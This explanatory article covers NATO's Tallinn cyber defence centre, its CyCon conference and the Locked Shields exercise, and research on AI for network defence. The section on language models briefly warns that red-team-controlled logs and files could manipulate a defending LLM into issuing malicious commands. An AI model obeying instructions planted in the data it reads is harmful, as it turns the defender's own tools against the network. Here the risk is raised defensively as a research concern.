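# The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn and its work on AI in cyber conflict

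## What is the CCDCOE, and what happens at CyCon?

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, is a multinational body that researches cyber conflict, trains officers and officials, and runs exercises. It opened in 2008. NATO accredits the centre but neither funds nor commands it. Its best-known activities are the International Conference on Cyber Conflict (CyCon), held in Tallinn each year, and Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which teams defend working computer systems against live attackers. The centre also hosts the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how existing international law applies to cyber operations.

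Much of this work has involved artificial intelligence (AI) in recent years. In particular, the research raises the questions of how far AI can defend a network and how the law applies to software that chooses and carries out cyber actions without a person approving each one.

### Why the centre is in Tallinn

Estonia proposed the centre in 2003, a year before it joined NATO. At the 2006 Riga summit, the allies listed cyberattacks among the threats to their common security and accepted that protecting information systems would take long-term programmes. The proposal became urgent the following spring, when Estonia itself came under cyberattack.

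On 27 April 2007, during a dispute with Russia over moving a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier of Tallinn, hackers began attacking the websites of Estonia's parliament, ministries, banks, newspapers and broadcasters. They also reached systems whose addresses the public would not normally know, including some that handled telephone service and payments.

Most of the attacks that ordinary Estonians noticed were distributed denial-of-service attacks. These overload a web server or its internet connection with traffic, so real visitors cannot get through and the site appears to be down. Defenders could easily block traffic from a single address, so attackers use many machines. Often they use a botnet, a network of other people's computers infected with software that lets a remote operator control them. In Estonia, the methods ranged from individuals sending ping floods (a ping is a short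 message that checks whether a machine is reachable, and each reply uses up capacity) to rented botnets that normally sent spam. Denial-of-service attacks do not require breaking into the target, and service usually returns when the traffic stops. Some attackers also defaced the Estonian Reform Party's website and filled the comment pages of news portals with spam.

It is still unclear who organised the attacks. The Estonian government quickly blamed the Kremlin, but Jaak Aaviksoo, the defence minister, later conceded that he could not be certain Russian agencies had run them. Russia denied involvement and refused Estonia's request for help with the investigation. In January 2008 an Estonian court fined a student, Dmitri Galushkevich, about $1,640 for attacking the Reform Party's site. In 2009 a member of the pro-Kremlin youth group Nashi claimed responsibility for the campaign, but experts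 have doubted this.

The attacks were technically unremarkable. Mike Witt, then deputy director of the US government's computer emergency team, called them significant for Estonia but not significant in scale. James Hendler, a former chief scientist at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, described them as "more like a cyber riot than a military attack".

The 2007 attacks had larger consequences inside NATO. The alliance reviewed its defences, reported to its defence ministers in October 2007 and approved a cyber defence policy in January 2008. Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain founded the centre on 14 May 2008. NATO gave it full accreditation on 28 October, when it also gained the status of an international military organisation. The proposal for the centre was already four years old when the attacks gave the allies a reason to act on it, so the common description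 of the centre as a direct result of the attacks is only partly right.

### Who pays for it and who steers it

A NATO centre of excellence is an institution that member states set up and pay for, and that NATO accredits because its speciality is useful to the whole alliance. According to *4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (Czosseck, Ottis and Ziolkowski, 2012), the proceedings of that year's CyCon, the Tallinn centre is legally "not part of NATO's command or force structure", and NATO does not fund it. It belongs to a wider framework that supports the command arrangements.

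In practice, the centre is outside NATO's chain of command and isn't responsible for defending the alliance's own networks. NATO has a separate Cyber Security Centre, whose chief was an invited speaker at CyCon in 2026. NATO also has its own flagship cyber exercise, Cyber Coalition, which brought together more than 1,300 defenders in 2025 with support from the Tallinn centre, according to NATO CCDCOE. But the centre does have a formal role in what the alliance's personnel learn, as department head for cyberspace operations in NATO's system of training and education.

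The sponsoring nations fund the centre, send staff to Tallinn, and have representatives on the steering committee that controls it. Only NATO members can be sponsors. There were eleven in 2012, including the United States, and 32 by March 2024, the same number as NATO has members.

States outside NATO can join as contributing participants, and seven had done so by the same date. Austria was the first, and Ireland joined in 2019, followed by South Korea and Japan in 2022. Ukraine applied in August 2021. Hungary blocked the application at first, but Ukraine was admitted in early March 2022, about a week after Russia's full-scale invasion began.

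That makes 39 countries. *Securing Tomorrow* (2026), a review of that year's CyCon written by Julia Vassileva, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, and published by the Center, gave the same total in June 2026. These countries provide experts from armed forces, governments, universities and industry. Tõnis Saar has directed the centre since 31 July 2025, when he succeeded Mart Noorma.

The centre's work covers technology, strategy, operations and law. In 2025 it included a handbook for cyber commanders, a policy brief on threats to ports and a project on battlefield connectivity over 5G. Besides Locked Shields, the centre runs a second exercise, Crossed Swords, which it describes as a test of cyber operations and of coordination across military domains.

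### Whose view a publication carries

The CCDCOE's publications are not in themselves NATO policy, though NATO's name on the cover makes them easy to mistake for it. Member governments decide NATO policy in the alliance's own bodies, and the CCDCOE, a research centre outside the NATO command structure, cannot decide it for them.

The policy briefs, handbooks and papers that the centre's staff write express the views of those researchers, or at most of the centre. CyCon papers are further removed from the centre, because most of their authors work elsewhere, at universities, ministries or companies. According to the legal notice that Czosseck and colleagues printed in the 2012 proceedings, the papers contain only their authors' opinions, which may differ from those of the centre, NATO or any government. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and original enough to publish, and their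 approval doesn't commit any of the 39 countries to its conclusions.

The Tallinn Manual has more influence than any conference paper, but it too represents only the views of the experts who drafted it, and governments are free to disagree. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), a set of posts on a blog at the US military academy at West Point. The drafters disagreed about which cyber operations legally count as attacks, and states have since taken different positions on this.

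### How CyCon works

The centre held the first conference in June 2009 as the Conference on Cyber Warfare. Its papers, collected in *The Virtual Battlefield*, dealt with attribution (working out who is behind an attack), the calculation of damage, the security of critical infrastructure, jurisdiction and ethics. The 2012 conference had two parallel tracks, one on law and policy and one on technology, with a separate session on strategy. CyCon now has three tracks, one on law, one on strategy and policy, and one on technology.

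Authors have to register an abstract about eight months before CyCon. For the next edition, on 25–28 May 2027, NATO CCDCOE's *CyCon 2027* gives a deadline of 23 September 2026 for abstracts and 21 October for replies to authors. Full papers are due on 6 January, and authors learn on 17 February whether their papers have been accepted. A technical paper on AI is therefore more than four months old when it is presented, which matters because new models appear every few months.

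The reviewers are specialists, many from outside the centre. Vassileva has served on the law track's review committee every year since 2024, so she helped select the 2026 papers she describes. Authors and reviewers have sometimes overlapped. In 2012, eight members of the programme committee, including one of its chairs, wrote or co-wrote ten of the volume's contributions. This shows how small the field was, but it does not mean that anyone judged their own work.

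CyCon 2026, titled "Securing Tomorrow", ran from 26 to 29 May at a Tallinn hotel. Besides the papers, it had a day of workshops followed by keynote speeches and panels. In *A Welcome from the Director*, Saar presented speakers including the presidents of Estonia and the Czech Republic, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, the head of Ukraine's state service for communications security, a cybersecurity reporter and two podcast hosts. Companies helped support the event.

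About 800 people from nearly 50 countries came to CyCon 2026. The Estonian outlet AM headlined its report on the opening *Tallinnas alanud CyCon 2026 otsib tehisarust digitaalset kaitsekilpi* (2026), roughly "CyCon 2026, now open in Tallinn, looks to AI for a digital shield". The proceedings held only 21 papers, so a subject can dominate the panels while hardly appearing in the published research, or the reverse.

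### How much of CyCon is about AI

Liivoja wrote after the 2026 conference that the use of AI in armed conflict "has become a major focal area for CyCon". The proceedings provide a rough way to test this.

No paper title in the 2012 CyCon proceedings mentions AI, machine learning or autonomy. The foreword in Czosseck and colleagues puts the number of papers at 29, while the table of contents has 30 entries, one of them a reply to another paper. The papers cover sovereignty and neutrality in cyberspace, Russian and French policy, the military principle of manoeuvre, the command and control of cyber weapons, a botnet and the security of cars. The closest to AI is a paper on attribution by Bayesian reasoning, a statistical method in which an analyst revises the probability of a hypothesis as new evidence comes in. Titles don't show everything a paper discusses, though, and one edition is a weak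 baseline for a whole period.

Thirteen years later the count had risen to two papers out of 14, both technical. The contents list in NATO CCDCOE's *2025 17th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2025) has one paper on using AI to generate rules that verify security patches in military software, and another on using large language models (LLMs) to automate the work of a blue team, the defenders in an exercise. LLMs are AI models, trained on text, that can read and write language, code and commands. The legal papers of 2025 were about ransomware, satellites, the UN cybercrime convention and collective countermeasures, and none had AI in its title.

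Yet lawyers at the same conference were already discussing AI in sessions that the proceedings don't cover. Four experts sat on a panel about international law and AI in armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) includes posts based on conference presentations about the legal review of military AI and offensive cyber operations that use it.

By 2026 the legal discussion had reached the conference papers. In her Belfer Center review, Vassileva lists AI in military decision-making first among three trends in the proceedings and finds it prominent in both the legal and the technical tracks. She mentions several papers on how armed forces can build international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, into their purchases of military AI, and on whether using autonomous systems in war risks breaking established legal principles. Maria Tolppa of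 the centre's Law Branch singles out one of the procurement papers, Anke Allenhöfer's "Procuring Tomorrow", in her introduction to the Lieber Institute series. The technical work on AI dealt with detecting, analysing and responding to threats.

Vassileva does not give a total for AI papers. If "several" legal papers means at least three, and there were at least two technical ones, then at least five of the 21 papers, or roughly a quarter, concerned AI. This estimate is inferred from her wording and is not strictly comparable with the earlier figures, which come from titles alone. The increase is still fairly clear, from none in 2012 to two in 2025 and probably at least five in 2026, and the subjects now include law.

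Other evidence for Liivoja's remark is weaker than it looks. He points to the theme of the series he was writing for, but Tolppa presents that series as one on AI and IHL, so its contents could hardly have been about anything else. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) has the same limitation. Its four contributions grew out of talks at CyCon 2026, and all four authors have chapters in a forthcoming book on AI and the law of cyber operations. Both collections show that the conference produced enough legal work on AI to fill them, but not how much else was on the programme.

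The conference also covered much besides AI. The call for papers, NATO CCDCOE's *CyCon 2026*, listed seven topics and mentioned AI once, as an example of technological advance. The other two trends in Vassileva's review are deterrence and attribution, and cooperation among allies. Under those headings she places case studies of the rivalry between Iran and Israel and of Russian interference in elections, along with work on supply chains and on how well small firms are prepared. "A major focal area" is therefore a fair description of AI's place at the 2026 conference, as long as it isn't taken to mean the main one. The emphasis may shift again in 2027, when the theme is "Unified Response". Vassileva takes this theme as a sign of a move from developing capabilities to coordinating how allies and companies use them.

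## How does Locked Shields work, and what does it measure?

Locked Shields is a live-fire exercise in which the attacks are real but stay inside an isolated network. Its main purpose is to train the blue teams. They also compete for points, and the centre names the leading teams every year. In 2021 the organisers tried to keep the ranking private, but most teams posted their totals in the general chat and worked out the ranking.

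### The scenario and the teams

The scenario involves two fictional island countries in the northern Atlantic. Crimsonia attacks the critical infrastructure of its neighbour Berylia and wages an information war on simulated social media. Each blue team plays a multinational rapid reaction team helping Berylia. The teams all receive networks of the same design and start from identical conditions.

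The organisers form four more teams, which Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022), in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, describe from their own experience of running the scoring:

- The red team attacks on behalf of Crimsonia.
- The green team builds the network and keeps it running.
- The white team controls the exercise. It sets the legal and media tasks, investigates cheating and includes a group of people who play the ordinary users of Berylia's systems.
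- The yellow team follows the overall situation and grades the defenders' reports.

The organisers, including the red team, gather in Tallinn, while most blue teams connect remotely. Ottis (2024), a professor at Tallinn University of Technology who has served on the white team throughout the series, sets out the main rules in *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises*. The red team may use any type of attack, but it follows a campaign plan with timed objectives so that the blue teams face comparable pressure. Blue teams may not launch attacks or disconnect their systems from the network.

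Some attacks depend on tricking a person, for example into opening a malicious file. In the exercise, the red team skips the deception and asks a simulated user to open the file. Blue teams therefore practise containing the damage from such attacks, but not stopping people from falling for them.

### From hardening to recovery

*Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) reports that a blue team is responsible for more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including office computers, industrial control systems and 5G equipment. Other parts of the network represent power grids, satellite links, air defence and battle management. The paper divides the team's work into four stages: hardening, monitoring and response, reporting, and recovery.

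The team has a day to get to know the network, followed by two days of attacks. Hardening means closing as many weaknesses as possible before the attacks begin, and much of it depends on scripts written in advance. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis on the 2024 edition, gives examples from interviews with members of four teams (F, H, J and P). Team P, which won, automated its first 30 minutes and did most of the rest by hand. Team J had prepared a script against attacks through users' machines, but because of a misunderstanding nobody ran it, and the first wave of those attacks succeeded.

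During monitoring and response, the defenders watch for signs of intrusion and try to remove the attackers. Team J blocked outgoing connections from many of its machines, which cut malware off from the servers the red team used to control it. A defending team also has to keep its superiors informed by submitting a situation report and a report on the attackers' methods in each phase of the exercise.

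Recovery means getting damaged systems back into service, from backups or with the organisers' help. When Team P lost a machine, it restored a backup of the application on another and redirected traffic there. Teams can also reset a compromised machine to its original state, but lose points for it.

### How the scoring works

The main categories, as Mäses and colleagues describe them for 2022, were these:

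| Category | What the team has to do | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Keep services running | Automated checks every few minutes |
| Usability | Keep systems usable for ordinary people | Simulated users, who open a ticket when something fails |
| Attacks | Stop attacks on websites, networks and users' machines | The red team's successes, which cost points |
| Forensics | Find traces of an intruder in evidence files | Mostly automated marking |
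| Reporting | Describe the situation and the threat | Human graders |
| Legal and media | Give legal advice, answer journalists, handle social media | Human graders |

Technical tasks usually make up 65–75% of the score. Teams also practise strategic decision-making at national level, although the 2024 results that Tammsoo reproduces have no separate category for it.

Availability and usability together count as much as the attacks in the scoring. The organisers chose this weighting to discourage teams from protecting systems by taking them offline. The red team usually starts by stealing or altering data and leaves attacks on availability until the end, so if a service fails earlier, an overcautious defender has usually caused it.

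Suppose the red team has taken over a server that manages part of the power grid. The rules forbid unplugging it, but blocking all its traffic at the firewall would have much the same effect. The attacker would lose access, and so would the people who need the server, possibly including neighbouring teams that depend on the same power supply.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team loses one point for each failed check, that checks run every two minutes, and that it would lose 60 points if the attacker succeeded again. Blocking the server then loses the team 30 points an hour. If the team can clean the server in half an hour, it gives up 15 points to save 60. After two hours, it has lost as many points from the outage as it would have from the attack, not counting any complaints from users. A skilled team would try to block only the attacker's connection and remove the malware while the power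 stayed on.

The actual calculation is nonlinear. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes the automated scoring system, which originally used an exponential curve. Since 2021 the organisers have used an S-shaped one. The idea is that users tolerate a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and finally stop caring whether a nearly useless service works 5% or 10% of the time. Mäses and colleagues say research is still needed to show whether real users behave this way.

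Mäses and colleagues show this trade-off by comparing three teams with similar total scores. Two kept their services running well but let in more attacks, while the third did the opposite. In 2024, Team F put its web applications in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an intruder can reach, but did little to repair the applications themselves. The red team could deface the sites and steal data from them, but could not bring down the web servers.

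Tammsoo's figures also show how much the total depends on work other than defending machines. The attack column here adds up the penalties for three types of attack:

| Team | Attacks | Availability | Usability | Forensics | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | −6,361 | 16,368 | 9,120 | 6,210 | 9,511 | 54,003 |
| H | −9,610 | 14,908 | 8,411 | 8,406 | 14,505 | 55,069 |
| J | −4,291 | 15,634 | 9,752 | 7,989 | 12,158 | 62,527 |
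| P | −4,658 | 16,463 | 10,371 | 8,518 | 14,478 | 63,053 |

Team H lost more points to attacks than Team F and had worse availability and usability. It still finished ahead, mainly because its lawyers scored almost 5,000 points more. That is reasonable for an exercise in managing a national crisis, but only the separate category scores show how well a team defended its network.

### The 2026 edition

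The centre tests the environment each spring in the Partners' Run, a full rehearsal for universities, companies and defence organisations. On 25–26 March 2026, 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks. A team of more than 120 people from the University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League won for the second year running after preparing since December, the University of Tartu (2026) reported. The organisers use what they learn to improve the environment for the national teams, exercise director Dan Ungureanu said in *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026), an article by USTP, an Austrian university that took part.

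The main exercise followed in April, with attacks on the 22nd and 23rd. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports 41 nations, more than 4,000 people, 16 teams and about 8,000 attacks, or roughly 500 per team if the red team spread them evenly. The organisers added a new election system to the networks that the teams had to protect. Ukraine played in a joint team with Romania and Moldova.

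The centre named the three leading teams without ranking them. The order comes from *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026), published by LMT, a Latvian telecoms company with seven employees on the winning team. Latvia and Singapore came first; Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland came second; and France and Sweden came third. The partnerships change from year to year, so the results are a poor guide to how good any one country is. In 2025, the top three included a Germany-Singapore team and a France-Poland team.

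The first edition, in 2010, had four nations and 60 people, according to Kovacs's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). It was then called Baltic Cyber Shield, and the present name dates from 2012. More recently, the exercise has grown through larger teams. The Stack's *Finland wins NATO cyber exercise Locked Shields* (2022) describes 24 teams of 50 people and 8,000 attacks. By 2024 there were only 18 teams, but the four that Tammsoo studied had between 118 and 285 members. There were still about 8,000 attacks that year, and again in 2026.

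### Where AI comes in

At least one blue team, Team P, used a large language model in 2024. The member who dealt with the simulated users had it draft quick replies to their tickets. The centre added "AI-driven narratives" to the exercise the following year, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). In 2026 it said that industry and academic partners had helped to integrate AI "across key components of the exercise", without saying which. The team from NATO, Norway and Iceland also had the chance to test AI tools, according to *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) by NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency.

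A week after the 2026 exercise, a representative of the centre went much further, telling Rozouvan (2026) that LLMs are a "massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence, with few restrictions on what they can do for either. The representative added that LLMs had not existed in this form even a year earlier. The comments appeared in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, an article for the defence publisher Janes.

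This is a judgement by people who watched the exercise closely. The centre's announcements give no measurements to support it, such as the scores of teams with and without LLMs or the time the red team needed to break in. The statement also leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more, which is what a defender most needs to know.

The centre has gone further with AI in Crossed Swords, its more offensive exercise. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the November 2026 edition brought in AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so they can take actions.

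### How realistic is it?

The organisers argue that the exercise is realistic partly because industry helps to build it. More than 100 industry partners contributed in 2026, including Siemens, Ericsson and Hitachi Energy, which make the kinds of equipment that the teams defend. Ungureanu also told SecurityWeek (2025) that countries frequently face attacks like the simulated ones, including ransomware and disruption of critical infrastructure, but that many never become public.

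Participants tend to stress the pressure of the exercise. Pihelgas, who designed the availability scoring, played in the 2026 Partners' Run and wrote about it on a software company's community site. Pihelgas (2026) argues that people in a controlled lab can easily assume that plans are clear and that everyone will coordinate, while an exercise tests those assumptions immediately. Tammsoo's interviews support this with examples of problems that can also happen in a real organisation. Scripts failed because the network had changed since the previous year, monitoring software overloaded the machines, and information didn't reach the people who needed it.

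The most important doubts about Locked Shields concern its short timescale. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wrote a case study of the exercise for CyCon 2022. According to Tammsoo's summary, the study found that live-fire exercises expose weaknesses and build technical skill but are less suited to training for long campaigns. Smeets and Brita Achberger develop the point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*. A real intruder may install a back door and use it only many months later, and much state cyber activity consists of linked operations over several years that never amount to an armed attack. Locked Shields instead runs two days of highly disruptive attacks, which may mislead officials about what cyber conflict is usually like.

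Smeets and Achberger also doubt that the exercise can teach collective defence. Early editions gave extra points for helping other teams, but the organisers found cooperation hard to measure and to reconcile with a competition. The centre says its new 2025 scoring system rewards collaboration, but it hasn't explained in its announcement how it overcame the measurement problem.

The exercise also encourages tactics that would make less sense elsewhere. The member of Team F whom Tammsoo interviewed assumed that the red team knew every flaw in the network, so fixing 19 out of 20 serious flaws would be no better than fixing none. A real attacker has to find the flaws first, so fixing 19 would help a great deal. Team P found that the graders wanted different reports from those it would write in a real incident.

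Tammsoo's evidence comes from only seven interviews, held about nine months after the event, with members of four of the 18 teams. Two of those teams finished in the top three and the other two close to the average, so the thesis can't show what went wrong in the weakest teams. It links tactics to scores within the exercise but doesn't test whether high-scoring teams do better in real incidents. Even the evidence that participants learn from such exercises is often anecdotal, according to *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis that set out to measure learning at Locked Shields and Crossed Swords.

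The score is therefore best read as a comparison between teams that faced the same short, very intense crisis. Recordings of the exercise may be more useful for research than the ranking. Smeets and Achberger count such data among the main benefits of military cyber exercises, because organisers can log what both sides did and study it move by move afterwards.

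## How far can AI defend a network in Locked Shields?

AI can already help a blue team with many tasks, such as spotting suspicious traffic, reading logs and drafting reports. There is much less evidence that it can run a whole defence. Research on the question began with detection, and most measurements are still of detection.

### Finding the attackers' traffic

Attackers who have compromised a machine usually need to send it instructions and collect data from it. This command-and-control traffic is hard to spot because attackers encrypt it and use the same protocols as ordinary web traffic. Defenders can't read the contents, but they can see which addresses exchanged data, how many packets they sent and how large the packets were. A network flow is a summary record of one such exchange.

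In *Machine Learning-based Detection of C&C Channels*, a 2019 CyCon paper, Känzig, Meier and colleagues presented a detector that used only flows. They reasoned that a detector trained on past attacks could work on other networks, because malicious traffic looks similar everywhere even though harmless traffic varies. The detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts a flow through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the flow's largest packet exceeds a certain size, and the forest combines the trees' results.

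On one team's recordings from Locked Shields 2017 and 2018, 99% of the flows the detector flagged were malicious (its precision), and it caught over 90% of the malicious flows (its recall). Känzig and colleagues calculated that it would have found 10 of the attackers' 12 servers in the first hours of the 2018 exercise. The Swiss blue team used the method in 2019, according to CYD Campus, the cyber research centre of the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse.

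Klein, van der Mei and colleagues looked for anything unusual in data from the 2017 exercise, in which only some of the attacks were labelled. Among 500 anomalies their models flagged, they found 50 previously unknown intrusions. That is useful to investigators after the event, but a team in the middle of an exercise would have had to check ten anomalies for each new intrusion.

### Does a detector work on a new network?

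Incident responders often have to search networks they have never seen. In *Towards Generalizing Machine Learning Models to Detect Command and Control Attack Traffic*, Gehri, Meier and colleagues (2023) tested whether the 2019 approach would help with this. They had five recordings, four from country A's blue team and one from country B's. They listed the attackers' addresses using the red team's activity reports and labelled every flow to or from those addresses as malicious.

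They then trained a detector on one year of Country A's traffic at a time and tested it on all five recordings. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a low value for either measure pulls the score down.

| Trained on | A, 2017 | A, 2018 | A, 2019 | A, 2021 | B, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
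| A, 2017 | 0.993 | 0.966 | 0.007 | 0.856 | 0.215 |
| A, 2018 | 0.945 | 0.993 | 0.060 | 0.806 | 0.167 |
| A, 2019 | 0.743 | 0.928 | 0.791 | 0.351 | 0.000 |
| A, 2021 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.038 | 0.986 | 0.158 |
| All four A years | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.638 | 0.989 | 0.185 |

The 2019 recording was unusual because only about 4,000 of its 63 million flows were malicious, and in some of those the attackers' server never responded.

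The failure on Country B's traffic is more worrying because both countries played in the same 2021 exercise, where all teams started with networks of the same design. The detectors relied heavily on packet size. In Country A's recordings, infected machines regularly checked in with the attackers' server and received replies of a typical size. In Country B's, many malicious flows had empty replies, and the rest contained much larger packets than the detectors had been trained on.

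For the last row of the table, Gehri and colleagues trained the detector on all four of Country A's years and left out features that depend on timing, such as the gaps between packets. The scores for Country A became more consistent, but those years were in the training data, so only the Country B column shows how well the detector works on a new network. It caught 11% of the malicious flows there, and about half of its alerts were wrong.

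### Why false alarms are such a problem

Labelled recordings of real attacks are scarce because victims rarely want to share them and often nobody knows exactly which traffic was malicious. In an exercise, the red team's records largely show which traffic was malicious.

Dijk and colleagues therefore published LSPR24, a dataset from the 2024 Partners' Run. It has 20 million flows recorded over 31.6 hours, and more than 6 million log entries. The traffic involves 13,000 addresses, 372 of them belonging to the red team. Its labels are more accurate than those of an earlier dataset, LSPR23, for attacks that pass through one compromised machine to reach another.

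Dijk and colleagues put the harmless traffic at around a million flows an hour. Suppose a detector wrongly flags just 0.1% of them. The team then gets 1,000 false alerts an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 100 malicious flows pass in the same hour and the detector catches 90 of them, only 90 of its 1,090 alerts are real, about 8%. (The dataset's totals give a lower average of some 630,000 flows an hour, which would still mean more than 600 false alerts.)

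The same detector could score much higher in a test where attacks are more common. If a tenth of all flows were malicious, there would be about 111,000 malicious flows alongside the million harmless ones. The detector would catch 100,000 of them and still raise 1,000 false alerts, so its precision would be 99%. The 2019 study had roughly these conditions and scores. Gehri and colleagues counted 10.7% malicious flows in Country A's 2017 recording and 8.7% in the one from 2018. High precision in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how precise a detector would be on a network where attacks are rare.

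Older tools also raise false alerts. Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection system (software that raises an alert when traffic looks like an attack), produced many in LSPR24, including at times when there was no malicious traffic.

One remedy is to judge machines instead of single flows. An infected machine usually contacts the attackers many times, so a detector can miss most of its flows and still find the machine. When Gehri and colleagues counted flagged flows for each address, their detector found about 33 of the 39 infected addresses in Country B's traffic and wrongly flagged 119 of the 3,185 harmless ones. People could check the roughly 150 flagged addresses, but a system that automatically blocked them all would cut off 119 harmless ones, and a blue team loses points when its services stop working.

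### The design for an automated blue team

A defence also has to decide what to do about an alert. Meier, Lavrenovs and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI-powered Player in Cyber Defence Exercises*, designed a blue team for Locked Shields that would need no human help once the exercise had started. It has five parts:

- Sensors collect data from applications, machines and the network. They also take in support tickets from the simulated users, the list of systems and passwords that the team receives, and the exercise's scoring data.
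- The situational awareness database stores all this together with outside information, such as known software flaws. It links records from different sources, for example a user's complaint and a change to the application that the user was trying to open.
- The AI engine learns what normal behaviour looks like, flags departures from it and estimates which response would work best under the scoring rules.
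- The control logic chooses the actions. Before the attacks begin, it also applies secure settings from templates that people have written in advance.
- Actuators carry out the actions, for example by changing a firewall rule, installing a patch, restoring a machine or answering a ticket.

Meier and colleagues give the example of a user who downloads and runs a malicious file. One sensor records the download, another reports an unknown program on the user's machine, and the traffic analysis flags a connection to an unfamiliar server. The control logic links the three events and treats them as an attack. It stops the program, deletes the file, prevents other machines from running it and blocks the server's address. It then writes a report for the organisers.

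Combining signs in this way could reduce false alarms, because a harmless event is less likely to trigger three sensors at once. The paper presented only a design, so how much it would help is unknown. Meier and colleagues left building the system and comparing it with human teams for later. By 2025 Meier and two students were demonstrating early prototypes on a simulated network, according to *Automation of Cyber Defense*, Swiss Cyber Storm's programme note for their talk.

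### What language models add

The 2021 design came before ChatGPT. In 2025, Dijk, Meier and colleagues went through the stages of the exercise again to see where LLMs would help.

During hardening, an LLM can look for flaws in code and insecure settings, and suggest corrections. Once the attacks begin, it can analyse traffic and logs, turn a user's complaint into a technical task, and write the commands to carry it out. For reporting, it can combine logs and timelines into a readable account. In recovery, it can help identify the affected systems, write scripts to restore them, and draft the lessons learned.

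Their example from log analysis shows what this means in practice. One record says that the user charlie logged in with a password from a certain address and port. Another says the same of the user oscar, with a different address and port. The program replaces the parts that can vary with an asterisk and gets a single template:

Accepted * for * from * port *

Thousands of login records then become one type of event, which a defender can count, search or filter. Older algorithms also do this, usually faster and with less computing power. But both records in the example contain the word "password", so a program that only compared them would treat that word as a fixed part of the message. The template correctly has an asterisk there, because people can also log in by other means, such as a digital key. Some LLMs can infer the correct template even when there are too few examples to show which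 parts vary.

Dijk and colleagues list six obstacles to a fully automated team:

- Training needs a lot of good data, and attacks in an exercise are less subtle and less varied than real ones.
- The system would have to write its own prompts and select the relevant logs, because an LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once.
- LLMs sometimes invent facts, and in a fully automated system nobody is there to notice.
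- Connecting all the parts is a large engineering job.
- The models can require a great deal of computing power.
- Progress is hard to measure when the exercise takes place only once a year.

They also warn that an attacker might manipulate an LLM into issuing malicious commands. A blue team would have particular reason to worry, since its LLM would read logs and files that the red team can influence.

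The list of uses rests mainly on other researchers' experiments outside Locked Shields. Dijk and colleagues did not measure how an LLM performs in a blue team. They recommend using LLMs first for support tickets, reports, faulty settings and combining data from several sources. Mistakes in a draft report do little harm if somebody reads it first, but a wrong command could take down a working service.

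### Can an agent plan the defence?

Before the attacks start, a team's leaders have to decide which systems matter most and how to divide up their people. Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026), in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, tested whether AI agents could write such a plan for Locked Shields 2025. They built five agents, most of which added something to the one before:

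| Agent | What it had |
|---|---|
| 1 | A simple prompt |
| 2 | A detailed prompt that followed published advice |
| 3 | The detailed prompt and a store of documents to search |
| 4 | The same, with the most relevant information placed directly in its instructions |
| 5 | The same, with a war-gaming tool that looked for weaknesses in the plan and suggested changes |

Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and on two models that a military team could run on its own hardware, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Sarjakivi and Moilanen ran every combination three times and kept the most complete and coherent plan from each, which left 15 plans out of 45. Three experts who had led their countries' blue teams judged the 15 plans.

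Agent 4 did best. Its plan scored 7 out of 10 overall and 80% on whether a team could carry it out. With GPT-5, it also got full marks for choosing which systems to protect first. All the other agents listed systems that didn't exist or left some out.

The war-gaming step made this plan worse. When Agent 5 tried to improve Agent 4's plan, it focused on technical details, some of them invented, and left out the complete list of systems to defend. Sarjakivi and Moilanen assume that the extra material distracted it from the original task.

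The agents were also poor at staffing. On average they chose teams 85% smaller than the human ones, which would mean 30 people instead of 200. This may be partly because the models learned from older texts, and Locked Shields teams have grown more than tenfold in ten years. A bigger team isn't always better, but the high-performing human teams were only 23% smaller than average.

The score of 7 out of 10 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because there were only three judges. On the yes/partially/no questions, one judge moving from yes to partially lowers a plan's score by 17 percentage points. Sarjakivi and Moilanen describe the judges' ratings as fairly consistent, but the judges did not score any human plans for comparison. The teams' actual plans were unavailable, so the researchers reconstructed the main decisions from reports written after the exercise.

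Keeping the best of three runs also raises the scores. If only one run in three produced a good plan, three runs would include at least one good plan about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). A commander could also run the agents three times and pick the best plan, but would need enough expertise to recognise it. The results varied so much between runs that Sarjakivi and Moilanen want people to check and steer the agents. They conclude that agents can significantly speed up planning. This is plausible for a first draft, but they report no timings.

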